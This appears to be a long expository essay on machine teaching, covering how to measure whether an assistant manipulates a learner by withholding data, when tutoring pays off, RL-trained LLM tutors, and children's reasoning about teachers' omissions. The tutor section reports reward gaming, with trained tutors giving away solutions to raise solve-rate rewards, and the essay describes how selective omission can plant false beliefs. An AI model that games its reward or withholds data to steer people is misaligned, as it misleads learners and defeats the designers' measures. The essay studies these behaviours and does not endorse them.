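Çelikok and colleagues call two datasets similar for a learner when some internal state is enlightened for both. They then infer that a learner who can manage the present dataset alone can also manage similar ones. Similarity isn't enough to support this inference, because the learner may be in a state that is enlightened for only one of the datasets. Suppose a user has picked up the rule "keep the first three variables", and the house-price file lists them in the order above. The user then builds the best model without help. The next file has four independent variables followed by two near-copies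 of each other, so the best model has five variables, but the user stops at three. The files are similar in Çelikok and colleagues' sense because someone who understood collinearity could have handled both, but that doesn't help a user who is following the rule. A judge has to test the learner on other tasks to find out whether a lesson has prepared the learner for them.

### Deciding what counts as all the data

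Definition 1 takes the dataset $D$ as given, which in the house example is whatever the file contains. If a colleague deletes two of the area figures before the session, the naive user would build the three-variable model on their own, and the assistant's manipulation level falls to zero. Yet the user sees the same three columns, builds the same model and learns just as little about collinearity as when the assistant hid the columns. The measure therefore does not account for any selection that somebody made before $D$ was fixed.

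The measure can also count against a teacher who improves the data. Suppose the file lists one house at ten times its real price. A user who fits a line to every row gets a distorted model. An assistant that removes the faulty row gets a positive manipulation level, although most people would call this cleaning the data. A judge could define $D$ as all the correct and relevant data, but would then have to decide which data qualify, and the teacher and its critics may disagree about that.

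It is also not always clear what the teacher's absence would mean. Carroll and colleagues consider this for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on a platform. Without the recommender, users might see posts at random or by date, use a competitor's recommender, or use no platform at all. Similarly, a pupil without a particular teacher might have a different teacher, a textbook or no lesson. Definition 1 uses the learner alone with the full record as the baseline, but that situation may not resemble anything that would have happened.

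Carroll and colleagues add that such a choice can hide a value judgement, since people might have become more polarised without the system. Similarly, moving the learner away from its unaided conclusion is not necessarily harmful, because that conclusion may be a prejudice or, as in the house example, a mistake.

The order of the data also affects what a learner concludes, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with the magic eggs. Definition 1 uses the learner's conclusion from $D$ but doesn't specify an order. A teacher can show people all the data and still influence them through its order alone. The manipulation level then depends on which order the judge assumes for the learner working alone.

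Some learners start without a dataset. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) studies learners that choose their own questions, so the teacher can only answer them. The teacher can plan its answers with the learner's later progress in mind. If one answer changes, the learner may ask different questions afterwards and collect different data. To apply Definition 1 here, a judge has to specify how someone who was not trying to teach would have answered each question, including questions the learner never asked.

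### When there is too much to take in

A learner may be unable to use the whole dataset even if everyone agrees on what it is. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* when they tried to define how a user's tastes would develop naturally. Ideally, they would have compared the tastes a user develops under the recommender with those of an "omniscient" user who could see and process all the available content. They call this impractical because nobody can collect data from such a user, so they instead used the tastes a user would develop if the recommendations were random.

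The equivalent for a teacher would be to give the learner a random sample no larger than the lesson. Suppose the naive house-price user has time for only three of the five columns and takes whatever they see. A random pick leads to a best model three times in ten, while the assistant that shows age, distance and one area figure leads to one every time, so it clearly makes a difference. But the average Hamming distance between its result and the result of a random pick is 2.4, the same as for any other lesson of three columns, including the harmful one that shows only area figures. So with this baseline, the judge does better to compare how often each conclusion occurs.

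A difference from a random sample can also be a sign of considerate teaching. For example, Patil and colleagues' model of a learner with limited memory did better with well-chosen examples than with random ones. If a judge instead imagined the learner with enough memory for all the data, this would be a different learner from the one the teacher taught, because the memory limit is part of the procedure that turns data into a conclusion.

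### How the choice of distance changes the verdict

Hamming distance gives an odd result for users who understand collinearity. Suppose such a user, working alone, would keep the agent's area figure. The assistant shows only the surveyor's figure, so the user keeps that instead. The models 11010 and 11100 differ at two positions, so the level is 2, the same as for the naive user, even though the assistant has only changed which of three nearly identical columns the model includes.

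The penalty that Çelikok and colleagues use in their simulations handles this case better. It adds one unit for each missing independent variable and one for each surplus duplicate, whichever duplicate the user keeps. The penalty isn't the Hamming distance to any single model, although they describe it as a Hamming distance.

The three-variable and five-variable models make almost the same predictions, because near-copies add almost no information. If we compare predictions, the assistant that hid two columns would therefore have a level close to zero. That would be fair if the user only wanted to predict prices, but the user also wants to know which variables matter, and the two models differ on that.

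Comparing the weights does not reliably address that, because duplicates make the weights, and therefore the level, meaningless. If the area figures were exact copies, weights of 3, 0 and 0 could fit exactly as well as 100, −97 and 0, although the straight-line distance between the two sets is about 137. The level would depend on which solution the user's software returned.

For learners whose conclusion is a set of probabilities, Çelikok and colleagues mention the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a learner would think a claim 50% likely without the teacher, who makes them certain of it. The divergence is infinite if the unaided belief comes first, as in Definition 1, but only one bit if the taught belief does.

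All the distances that the definition allows agree on when the level is exactly zero, and the short argument for Proposition 1 relies only on this. But exact zeros are rare when a model contains continuous numbers. For example, a learner who finds a cut-off on a line from two well-placed points may get an answer that differs by about a thousandth from the one they would have got from a thousand points. A judge has to decide how small a difference to ignore, and that depends on what the learner will use the model for.

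### Finding out what the learner would have concluded

If the learner is a program, a researcher can save a copy before the lesson, run it on the whole dataset and compare the results. One run may not be enough, because a learner's choices can be partly random. In the regression example, users accept suggestions with some probability. If a naive user accepts each of the five variables with probability 0.96, they take all five only about 82% of the time, and two unaided runs differ by 0.38 variables on average. The judge should therefore repeat the runs and subtract the difference that arises without a teacher.

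An experimenter can't observe what the same person would conclude both with the teacher and alone. Randomly assigning people to learn one way or the other shows only how common each conclusion is in each group. If half of each group answers yes to a question, the teacher may have changed nobody's answer or everybody's.

A judge can also show a person the hidden data after the lesson and see whether they revise their model. With the probabilities from the regression example, a naive user who then sees the other two area figures adds both with probability 0.92, while a user who understands collinearity does so with probability 0.05. This test shows the learner's state after teaching only if people are willing to reopen a finished model. Some may keep the old model because they are loyal to the teacher or tired.

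Another possibility is to predict the missing conclusion from records of how people behaved. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their study of recommenders, using simulated users whose real tastes they could check. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how tastes would develop under other recommenders. Their distance takes the items a user chose and subtracts how engaging those items would have been to the user with baseline tastes from how engaging they were with the tastes the user actually developed. Their results give these distances from the random baseline:

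| Recommender | True distance | Distance estimated from records |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for long-term engagement | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained with a penalty for shifting tastes | 0.71 | 1.54 |

The estimates rank the two recommenders correctly, but the sizes are badly wrong. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers knew the general form of the rule users followed when choosing items. This suggests that predictions from records may help a judge compare two teachers, but that a single estimated level deserves little trust.

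Little evidence exists yet on how the measure works with people. *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for AI Assistants* (2023), the doctoral thesis that includes Çelikok and colleagues' framework, reports a user study of a different task, in which an assistant learns a person's preferences from feedback. The results on teaching concepts come from simulated users, whose unaided conclusions the researchers could compute.

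## Choosing between hiding data and teaching the missing concept

The regression assistant has to decide during the session whether to hide the duplicates or explain collinearity, and it doesn't know for certain whether the user already understands the concept. Çelikok and colleagues model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a standard model of someone who acts step by step and infers a hidden part of the situation from what happens after each action.

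Here the assistant cannot observe the user's internal state. At each step it either suggests a variable or tries to tutor the user, and it revises its estimate of what the user understands whenever the user accepts or rejects a suggestion. A suggestion can help build the model, diagnose the user, or both. These aims can conflict, because a near-duplicate variable is useful for diagnosis but may end up in the model.

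An exact solution would need a plan for every possible sequence of answers, so Çelikok and colleagues use an approximation. The assistant assumes at random that the user does or doesn't understand collinearity, with probabilities that match its current estimate. It then simulates the rest of the session under different plans, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the process after the user responds.

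### Three objectives and one cost

To say which plan is best, Çelikok and colleagues set the teacher three objectives. The first (O1) is to help the learner reach the best model for the present dataset. The second (O2) is to leave the learner able to reach that model from the same dataset alone, and the third (O3) is to leave the learner able to do the same with similar datasets. Ordinary machine teaching has only O1. They combine the objectives in a cost that the teacher pays at the end of the lesson:

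$$g_T = u_1\, d(\theta_T, \theta^*) + u_2 \sum_{D'} d\big(\text{Alg}_{z_T}(D'),\, \theta^*(D')\big)$$

The first term is the distance between the learner's final model and the target. The second adds up, over later datasets $D'$, the distance between the best model and the one the learner would reach working alone, given their internal state $z_T$ after the lesson. The weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ set how much the present task and the later ones matter. Each action the teacher takes during the lesson also adds a penalty, which is larger for a tutoring attempt than for a suggestion because tutoring interrupts the user's work and takes more mental effort.

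The combined cost has no separate term for O2. Çelikok and colleagues first include one, the manipulation level at the end of the lesson, but then drop it because the present dataset can count as one of the later ones. This changes what counts toward the teacher's cost. Suppose one assistant hides two area figures from the naive house-price user, another shows all five columns, and neither explains anything. Their manipulation levels are 2 and 0, as before. Both users would make the same two errors if they later worked on the file alone, so the second term of the combined cost is equal. Showing all five columns also adds the cost of two errors in the present model. The formula therefore gives hiding columns a lower cost than showing everything without an explanation whenever $u_1$ is above zero.

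So the formula discourages hiding only indirectly, by making tutoring more attractive. A designer who objects to hiding itself would need to add the manipulation level back to the formula with its own weight. In this example, openness would then be preferable to hiding whenever that weight exceeded $u_1$.

### When tutoring pays for itself

Suppose the house-price assistant knows that its user is naive. Each tutoring attempt carries a penalty of 3, in units where one wrong variable carries a penalty of 1, and works half the time. An assistant that repeats the explanation until it works needs two attempts on average, for an expected penalty of 6. Hiding two of the area figures adds no penalty and gives an equally good model today. But on later datasets of the same kind, a naive user working alone includes two surplus variables, while a user who understands collinearity includes none. If $u_2$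 is 0.5, tutoring reduces the penalty by 1 on each later task, so it is the better choice only if there are more than six of them.

In general, tutoring pays when

$$N \times u_2 \times k > \frac{c}{\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of later tasks, $k$ the number of errors that understanding prevents on each, $c$ the cost of an attempt and $\eta$ its chance of success. With $c = 3$ and $k = 2$, the break-even point moves as follows:

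| Chance that an attempt works | Weight on later errors, $u_2$ | Expected cost of tutoring | Saving per later task | Later tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | never |

The weight on the present task, $u_1$, plays no part here because both policies produce the best model today.

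A failed explanation does not change the decision if the next one is just as likely to work. But failure usually suggests that the user is hard to teach. Suppose half of all naive users grasp an explanation with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The first explanation still works with probability 0.5. If it fails, the user is probably one of the slower ones, and the probability that a second explanation works drops to 0.32, which raises the break-even point from 6 later tasks to about 9.4. With eight later tasks, the assistant should explain once and, if that fails, either hide the duplicates or accept a worse model, as in Proposition 1.

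The assistant may also be unsure whether the user needs the explanation. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the user already understands collinearity, a single explanation has only a 25% chance of helping and is worthwhile only if more than 12 later tasks follow. Offering a near-duplicate first can help it decide. With the acceptance probabilities used earlier, 0.96 for a naive user and 0.21 for one who understands, the threshold falls to about 7.3 tasks if the user accepts the near-duplicate. If the user rejects it, the threshold rises to about 125, so the assistant can skip the explanation.

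We can also judge a teacher by working backwards from its choice to the assumptions that would justify it. With these numbers, hiding duplicates from a naive user who has 20 more datasets to analyse makes sense only if the assistant gives later errors a weight below 0.15 or expects the explanation to fail. The user might choose a different weight. Someone who has one regression to finish tonight may not want a lesson in statistics, while a doctoral student probably does. The formula doesn't specify whose preferences should set the weights.

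### What the simulations tested

Çelikok and colleagues tested the framework on simulated users who built regressions from 25 variables, 10 independent and 15 collinear. The best model contains all 10 independent variables and one collinear variable. They used the penalty described earlier, one unit for each missing independent variable or extra collinear one. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds, and tutoring worked half the time.

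In the first experiment, $u_2$ was zero, so only the present dataset mattered. The best policy was to hide the duplicates and never tutor. A teacher programmed never to tutor did better than the paper's planner, which tutored at several steps for no benefit because it relied on random sampling.

The second experiment had no teacher. On ten new datasets, simulated users who understood collinearity scored 2.18 on average, and users who did not scored 12.34, where lower is better. A user who included all 25 variables would score 14, and one who included none would score 10. The naive users therefore did worse than an empty model, although an empty model could not predict anything. The measure suits a user who wants to know which variables matter, but it is not much use for judging how well a model predicts.

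In the third experiment, both weights were 0.5, and the planner had ten further datasets to estimate the user's solo performance from. The tutoring teacher now had a lower total cost than the teacher that never tutored or the one that acted at random, and its users came to understand collinearity early in the session. This fits the break-even calculation. Understanding prevented about 10 errors per dataset, which at a weight of 0.5 lowered the total cost by about 5. If each tutoring attempt added 3 to the total cost, as in the house example, two later datasets would be enough to offset the tutoring.

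The formula adds up the errors on later datasets, but in the 2020 version of the paper Çelikok and colleagues describe the ten extra datasets as a way to estimate the mean of the learner's future losses. Understanding would be worth about 51 in this experiment if the errors are summed, but only about 5 if they are averaged. In the house example, the mean saving is 1 however many tasks follow, so tutoring at an expected cost of 6 would never be worthwhile. A designer can avoid the problem by estimating the average saving from a sample of datasets, then multiplying it by the number of tasks the learner is likely to face.

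The most important limitation is that Çelikok and colleagues simulated the users with the same model that the teacher assumes. The experiments show that the planner can find a sensible policy if that model is right. They don't test whether real people accept variables according to the assumed rule, whether explaining collinearity changes what people do, or whether a teacher could detect that change from their choices. The 2.18 and 12.34 compare two kinds of user that the researchers defined in advance, so they measure the value of understanding collinearity, not the success of any lesson.

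Even small departures from the model can reverse the decision. If the house-price user, unlike the simulated ones, has a 10% chance of forgetting about collinearity after each later task, the break-even point rises from six tasks to about nine. With a 20% chance, the explanation saves at most 5 in total, which is less than its expected cost of 6. In the 2020 version, Çelikok and colleagues call the framework preliminary and say that it cannot be applied directly to tutoring software.

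### How people decide what to teach

Some evidence comes from real teachers, including very young ones. Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014), in *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, tested whether children will make an extra effort to show a learner how something works when the learner wants to know. They gave 48 children aged four to six a toy with two blocks, two mats and two lights. A blue block on either mat turned on the red light, and a yellow block on either mat turned on the green one. One mat was beside the child. The other was about six feet away, and the child had to walk round or climb on a table to get there.

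After the children had played with the toy, the experimenter brought out an Elmo puppet that knew nothing about it. She told half the children that Elmo wanted to see the red and green lights, which they could show him by putting both blocks on the near mat. She told the others that Elmo wanted to learn how the toy worked. To teach him that, a child also had to use the far mat, because otherwise Elmo could not tell that the mat made no difference.

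Of the 24 children who had to teach Elmo, 13 gave him enough evidence to work out the toy, compared with 4 of the 24 who only had to show the lights. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they used the near mat, but the teaching group used the far mat 4.88 times on average, compared with 1.42 for the other group. The teaching group also gave more informative evidence within their first four actions, so their better evidence did not come only from continuing for longer.

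A child could put effort into teaching without fully understanding the toy. Eleven of the children who were teaching had answered at least one question about it wrongly, and they demonstrated about as much as the children who had got everything right. The experimenter had also told the children what Elmo wanted, so they did not have to decide what would be good for him. Gweon and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to teach something the learner can use repeatedly, which would correspond to a large $N$ in the break-even calculation. This experiment did not vary how often Elmo would use what he learned.

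Later work gave children more choice over what to teach. In *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, children chose which of two toys to teach, and researchers varied how hard each toy's functions were to discover and how rewarding they were. The children's choices fitted a model in which the teacher keeps the learner's expected costs low and rewards high. According to Stanford University (2019), a team led by Gweon reported a similar result in which five- to seven-year-olds chose to teach things that were both rewarding and hard to learn alone.

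The regression example leaves out what the learner might discover alone, which affects the decision. Suppose the house-price user would notice the problem with duplicates without help after four more datasets. Explaining it today would then save only 4, however many datasets came later, which is less than the explanation's expected cost of 6.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, connect the choice directly to how long the learner will act alone. Their example is an expert guiding someone who is picking mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue ones are bad". The instruction works at once but is useless in a patch that has no spotted red mushroom. If the listener will make $H$ choices, starting with the present patch, the value of an utterance is

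$$\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}},$$

where the two $U$ terms are the rewards the listener can expect in this patch and in an average later one. With one choice to make, only the present counts. With four, the future has three quarters of the weight. This gives a reason for a particular pair of weights, where Çelikok and colleagues leave the teacher to pick them.

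In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, instructions worked better than descriptions only when the listener had few choices to make. When it had enough choices ahead, the best utterance described a feature irrelevant to the mushrooms in front of it. The researchers also ran an online experiment and report that their model predicted what human speakers did. So people seem to change what they teach when they expect the learner to act alone for longer.

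### What designers reward in AI tutors

Designers of AI tutors have to make this choice explicitly when they use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the tutor's dialogues and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring ones more common. Most designers use another language model as the student, because training takes a great many dialogues. The score can depend only on the next turn, or it can depend on what the student does after the tutoring ends.

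*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained to improve outcomes just one turn ahead. At each turn, the researchers collected several possible tutor replies and favored those that a trained student model predicted would lead to a correct next answer. GPT-4o also rated each reply against principles of good teaching. The trained tutor made correct next answers significantly more likely, and its teaching quality was comparable to that of GPT-4o, a much larger model. But a student may answer correctly only because the tutor made the question easy.

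Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, score the whole dialogue. Afterwards, the simulated student tries the same mathematics problem again with the dialogue still in view, and the tutor's reward is the share of correct attempts. A tutor can raise this share by giving the answer, so the researchers subtract a penalty $\lambda$ if any of several automated judges finds that the tutor gave the solution away or was otherwise unhelpful. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a tutor that gives the answer and gets a 100% solve rate scores 0.5, while one that guides the student to a 60% solve rate scores 0.6. Giving the answer increases the reward only if it raises the solve rate by more than $\lambda$.

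| Penalty $\lambda$ | Gain in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The gain in the table is a poor measure of learning, since the tutor with the largest gain told the student the solution nine times out of ten. That tutor resembles the policy in Çelikok and colleagues' first experiment that had the best result on the present task but taught the user nothing. The penalty improves the tutor's behavior, but it is based on the dialogue and still does not measure what the student can do alone.

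*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) comes closer to the second term of Çelikok and colleagues' cost. Its simulated student is tested on a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same solution method. Before the test, the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder, so the student can use only what it wrote itself. The tutor's reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves, minus a deduction if the tutor was long-winded. For example, a student that goes from 20% to 60% correct has gained 40 of a possible 80 points, so the reward before any deduction is 0.5. The tutor receives the reward only if another model judges that everything the tutor told the student was true and that the tutor did not hand over the solution.

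Macina and colleagues expected the new test to remove the tutor's incentive to give answers away. It did, but the tutor still gave some away. They trained four versions of a small tutor, one with the full method and three that each lacked one part of it. The full version gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues and the version without the two checks in 61%, but their students' gains were almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.23. The simulated student did about as well on the new problem whether it had worked out the earlier answer or copied it. A good result on one later problem is therefore weak evidence about how the tutor taught, at least with this student. The comparison used one model size and one training run per version, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

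The largest tutor in the study, with 27 billion parameters, learned to ask students to justify their reasoning more often, from 9.0% of its moves to 21.8%. But it stopped assigning independent work. Independent work prepares a student for later problems, and each training dialogue covered only one problem before the test, so the tutor was never rewarded for assigning it. Setting $u_2$ to zero likewise removes the reason to explain collinearity.

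The tutor's explanations also fell from 18.5% of its moves to 3.9%. This is partly because the checks penalise a tutor for giving too much away. The test also treats everything the tutor wrote as forgotten, so an explanation counts only if it leads the student to write something useful. Human students can remember what a teacher told them, so this reward may undervalue the kind of tutoring action Çelikok and colleagues have in mind.

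Counts of how often a tutor gives answers away also need care when compared across studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model not trained as a tutor, gave the solution in 29.3% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues found that the same model did so in 93%. Both groups used the same student model and problems from the same collection, but their judges and dialogue setups differed. Macina and colleagues also counted cases where the tutor left the student only a trivial step. Readers can therefore compare tutors within either study, but not between the two.

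Other designers have worked on how the tutor represents the student. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) condense the dialogue into a short estimate of the student's state, then choose general teaching moves that should lead the student to solve the target problem alone. *AdaTutor* (2026) represents the simulated student's knowledge as a list of skills that feedback can change. To test whether these changes mattered, its designers removed the original problem and dialogue and gave the student 300 new problems that needed the same skills. The student's accuracy was 5.0% using its state from before relevant feedback and 67.7% using its state from afterwards. An enlightened state should produce this kind of improvement, but the test covered only four skills and the designers had built the student to work this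 way.

The choice of simulated student also affects what the tutor learns. *StudentSim* (2026) reports a small chess trial in which the tutor's reward depended partly on how good a move the simulated student made after reading its advice. Training with a purpose-built student simulator produced a better tutor than training with GPT-5.4 playing the student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in all these systems between frequent rewards within the dialogue, which are easy to learn from but easy to exploit, and rewards for later results, which are closer to real learning but noisier and more dependent on the simulator. Of the 88 studies it examined, only 9 estimated the learner's state, used that estimate to choose a teaching action under an explicit teaching policy, and measured a result for the learner or the task.

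*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does plan ahead for real students. It treats the choice of the next Python exercise as a POMDP whose hidden state is the student's starting level, the highest level they could reach, and how fast they learn. After each exercise, the system updates its estimate of these from the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with a chatbot. It then simulates many sequences of exercises, picks the one that should lead to the best performance, and assigns the first exercise in it.

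This is much the same cycle that Çelikok and colleagues' planner follows, but Chung and colleagues used data from an earlier group of real students to calibrate their model of how students improve. In a trial with 770 high-school students, those who received the planned sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam without AI help than those who received a fixed sequence. Both groups had the same chatbot to explain things, so the trial supports planning which task comes next but doesn't show when a tutor should stop to explain a concept.

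## Detecting withheld data

Withholding means leaving out data that would have changed the learner's conclusion, while showing only true data. If an assistant teaching a user about house prices hides two of the three area figures, a judge who checks each number in the lesson will find them all correct. To detect the withholding, the judge has to ask how the teacher chose the examples and what the learner believed about that choice.

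### What five matching pairs are worth

In the earlier marble example, the learner assumed that five matching pairs were random draws. Suppose instead that someone opens the bags out of sight, draws two marbles from each, and shows the learner only the pairs that match. If the stack follows rule M, under which every marble is a coin toss, about half the bags will yield a matching pair, so this person needs to open about ten bags to find five genuine matching pairs.

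If the learner knows about the selection, the pairs tell it nothing. It was certain to see matching pairs under either rule, so each pair multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 2. After five pairs, the odds on rule U, that every bag holds a single colour, are still 1 to 1. The learner then draws one black marble fairly from a new bag and expects the next to be black with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\times 1+\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}=0.75.$$

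It would have expected the same without seeing the other bags. A learner who knows nothing about the selection expects black with probability 0.985.

Even a little suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the person shows only matching pairs and a 90% chance that the draws are random. Under M, five matching pairs then have a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/32, or about 0.13, so the odds on U are about 7.8 to 1. Further matching pairs can never raise the odds above 10 to 1, because their probability under M never falls below 0.1.

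A learner may also trust the person completely and be certain that if M were true, they would have found a mixed pair and shown it. For this learner, the absence of a mixed pair rules out M.

| What the learner believes about the choice | Odds on U after five matching pairs | Chance that the next marble is black |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs are random draws | 32 to 1 | 0.985 |
| The person shows only matching pairs | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
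| 10% chance of such selection, otherwise random | 7.8 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Under M, the person would certainly have found and shown a mixed pair | M ruled out | 1 |

The marbles are the same in every row. Knowing how many bags the person opened would settle the matter for a learner who knows the selection rule. Under U there are no mixed pairs to discard, so a single discarded bag shows that U is false.

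### What a learner expects of a helpful teacher

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes three assumptions a learner can make about how examples are chosen. Suppose a teacher is teaching the word "cat". Under weak sampling, the teacher points at a random object in the room and says whether it is a cat. Under strong sampling, the teacher points at a random cat. Under pedagogical sampling, the teacher chooses the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right idea, and the learner knows this.

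Two equations describe pedagogical sampling:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h\mid d)=\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P_{\text{teacher}}(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is the idea to teach, $d$ is the set of examples, and $P(h)$ is how likely the learner thought $h$ was before seeing the examples. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe $h$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. When $\alpha$ is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way. Each equation depends on the result of the other, so Shafto and colleagues start from random examples and recalculate both until the results stop changing.

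Suppose a toy squeaks, and a child thinks there is an even chance that it also lights up. The teacher demonstrates only things that work, because most parts of any toy do nothing. The child sees the squeak but no light.

If the child thinks the adult was trying parts at random, the probability that the toy only squeaks stays at 0.5. The child can infer more from a teacher who expects that reasoning and has $\alpha = 1$. If the toy also lights up, showing the squeak alone would leave the child's belief in the truth at 0.5, while showing both effects would raise it to 1, so the teacher shows the squeak alone only a third of the time. If the toy only squeaks, the teacher always shows the squeak alone. A child who sees only the squeak can therefore assign a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 to the toy only squeaking. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise this to 0.83 and then 0.875, approaching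 1.

The teacher never mentioned a light, and the child has become nearly sure that there isn't one. With a knowledgeable and helpful teacher, this inference is sound and saves a lot of pointless button-pressing. But a teacher who wants to hide the light can exploit it, and this works better the more the child trusts the teacher. If the child thinks there is a 90% chance that the teacher would have shown a light if there were one, the omission raises the child's false belief that there is no light from 0.5 to 0.91. If the child thinks that chance is only 50%, the belief rises to 0.67.

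Shafto and colleagues used a game with 73 students to test whether people reason this way. Eighteen of the students saw a rectangle on a board and chose points to help somebody else guess where it was. Of the points they placed inside the rectangle, 87% were in the corners, after adjusting for area. Students who guessed a rectangle from points a teacher had supposedly chosen drew it so that two inside points lay near its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

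No teacher was present, so the guessers relied on what they expected a teacher to do. If a real teacher put both points near the middle of the rectangle, such a guesser would draw it too small, even though both points were truly inside it.

### One function out of four

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested the prediction about omissions on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. The toy had four functions that were hard to spot: a squeak when someone pulled one tube out of another, a hidden light switch, a musical pad and a mirror inside a tube.

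The experimenter told 25 of the children that she would show them how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. She gave another 20 the same demonstration but broke off straight afterwards, claiming she had forgotten to write something down. With 20 more, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The last 20 saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

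| | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught, then interrupted | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Adult seemed not to know the toy | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The interrupted children saw the same actions and heard the same words as the taught children, but they had reason to think the demonstration was unfinished. The absence of other functions from it was therefore not evidence that the toy did nothing else. The taught children seem to have searched more narrowly because the lesson appeared complete.

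In a second experiment with 64 children, those taught directly tried 3.13 kinds of action on average. Children who overheard the lesson being given to another child tried 3.94, not many more, but those who overheard the experimenter teaching their parent tried 5.31. This makes sense if children assume that other children know about as much as they do, while an adult may need to see different things. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent. Still, a judge should consider everyone who hears a lesson, because an omission that is harmless for its intended audience may mislead somebody else.

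Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated the main comparison with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy. They added a lesson in which children explored the toy until they found a function themselves, and the adult then said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children later tried 5.75 kinds of action, compared with 4.44 for children who heard the same remark after the adult's own demonstration. Children who heard no such remark tried about six kinds.

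This result fits the model, because a teacher who did not pick the function has not left any others out. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers replaced children who could not find a function alone, and their planned comparisons showed no reliable difference in how many further functions the groups discovered. Another analysis of the same data found that the adult's remark reduced the variety of play overall. But the study still suggests that a teacher who lets the learner go first can point out what matters without implying that there is nothing else to find.

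### Noticing what a teacher left out

Learners can protect themselves once they know that a teacher leaves things out. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teacher demonstrate one function of a toy. Children who knew that the toy had three more functions rated the puppet clearly lower than children who knew that it had only one. In a further experiment, six-year-olds who had seen a teacher leave something out read less into that teacher's next demonstration and explored the new toy more widely.

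Younger children find this harder. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba showed children videos of two puppet teachers, each demonstrating one function of a toy to an Elmo puppet. One teacher's toy had only that function, and the other's had four. The children, who had already seen another adult discover everything each toy could do, rated each teacher's helpfulness from 0 to 20.

| Age | Teacher they saw first | Average rating, complete teacher | Average rating, omitting teacher |
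|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | Complete | 14.75 | 7.93 |
| 6–7 | Omitting | 15.86 | 8.57 |
| 5 | Complete | 16.28 | 10.31 |
| 5 | Omitting | 14.97 | 15.88 |
| 4 | Complete | 17.63 | 11.56 |
| 4 | Omitting | 16.81 | 15.00 |

The four- and five-year-olds rated the omitting teacher lower only if they had seen a complete lesson first. When the omitting teacher came first, the small differences in their ratings were not reliable. Starting with a teacher who named familiar objects correctly did not help 18 other children, so having already rated somebody as helpful was not enough. When 32 four-year-olds watched both toy teachers and then picked the better one, 72% chose the one who gave the complete lesson. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children have trouble imagining, without an example, what the teacher could have shown.

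The researchers left 34 of the younger children out of the main comparison because these children rated a teacher who called a ball a cup at least as highly as an accurate one. Including them did not change the pattern. A more important limitation is that all the children knew the toys' functions from another source. The experiments show that they could judge an omission they already knew about, but not that they would have detected one from the lesson alone. An adult with a single source on an unfamiliar subject lacks this outside knowledge and probably needs to compare the source with a second one.

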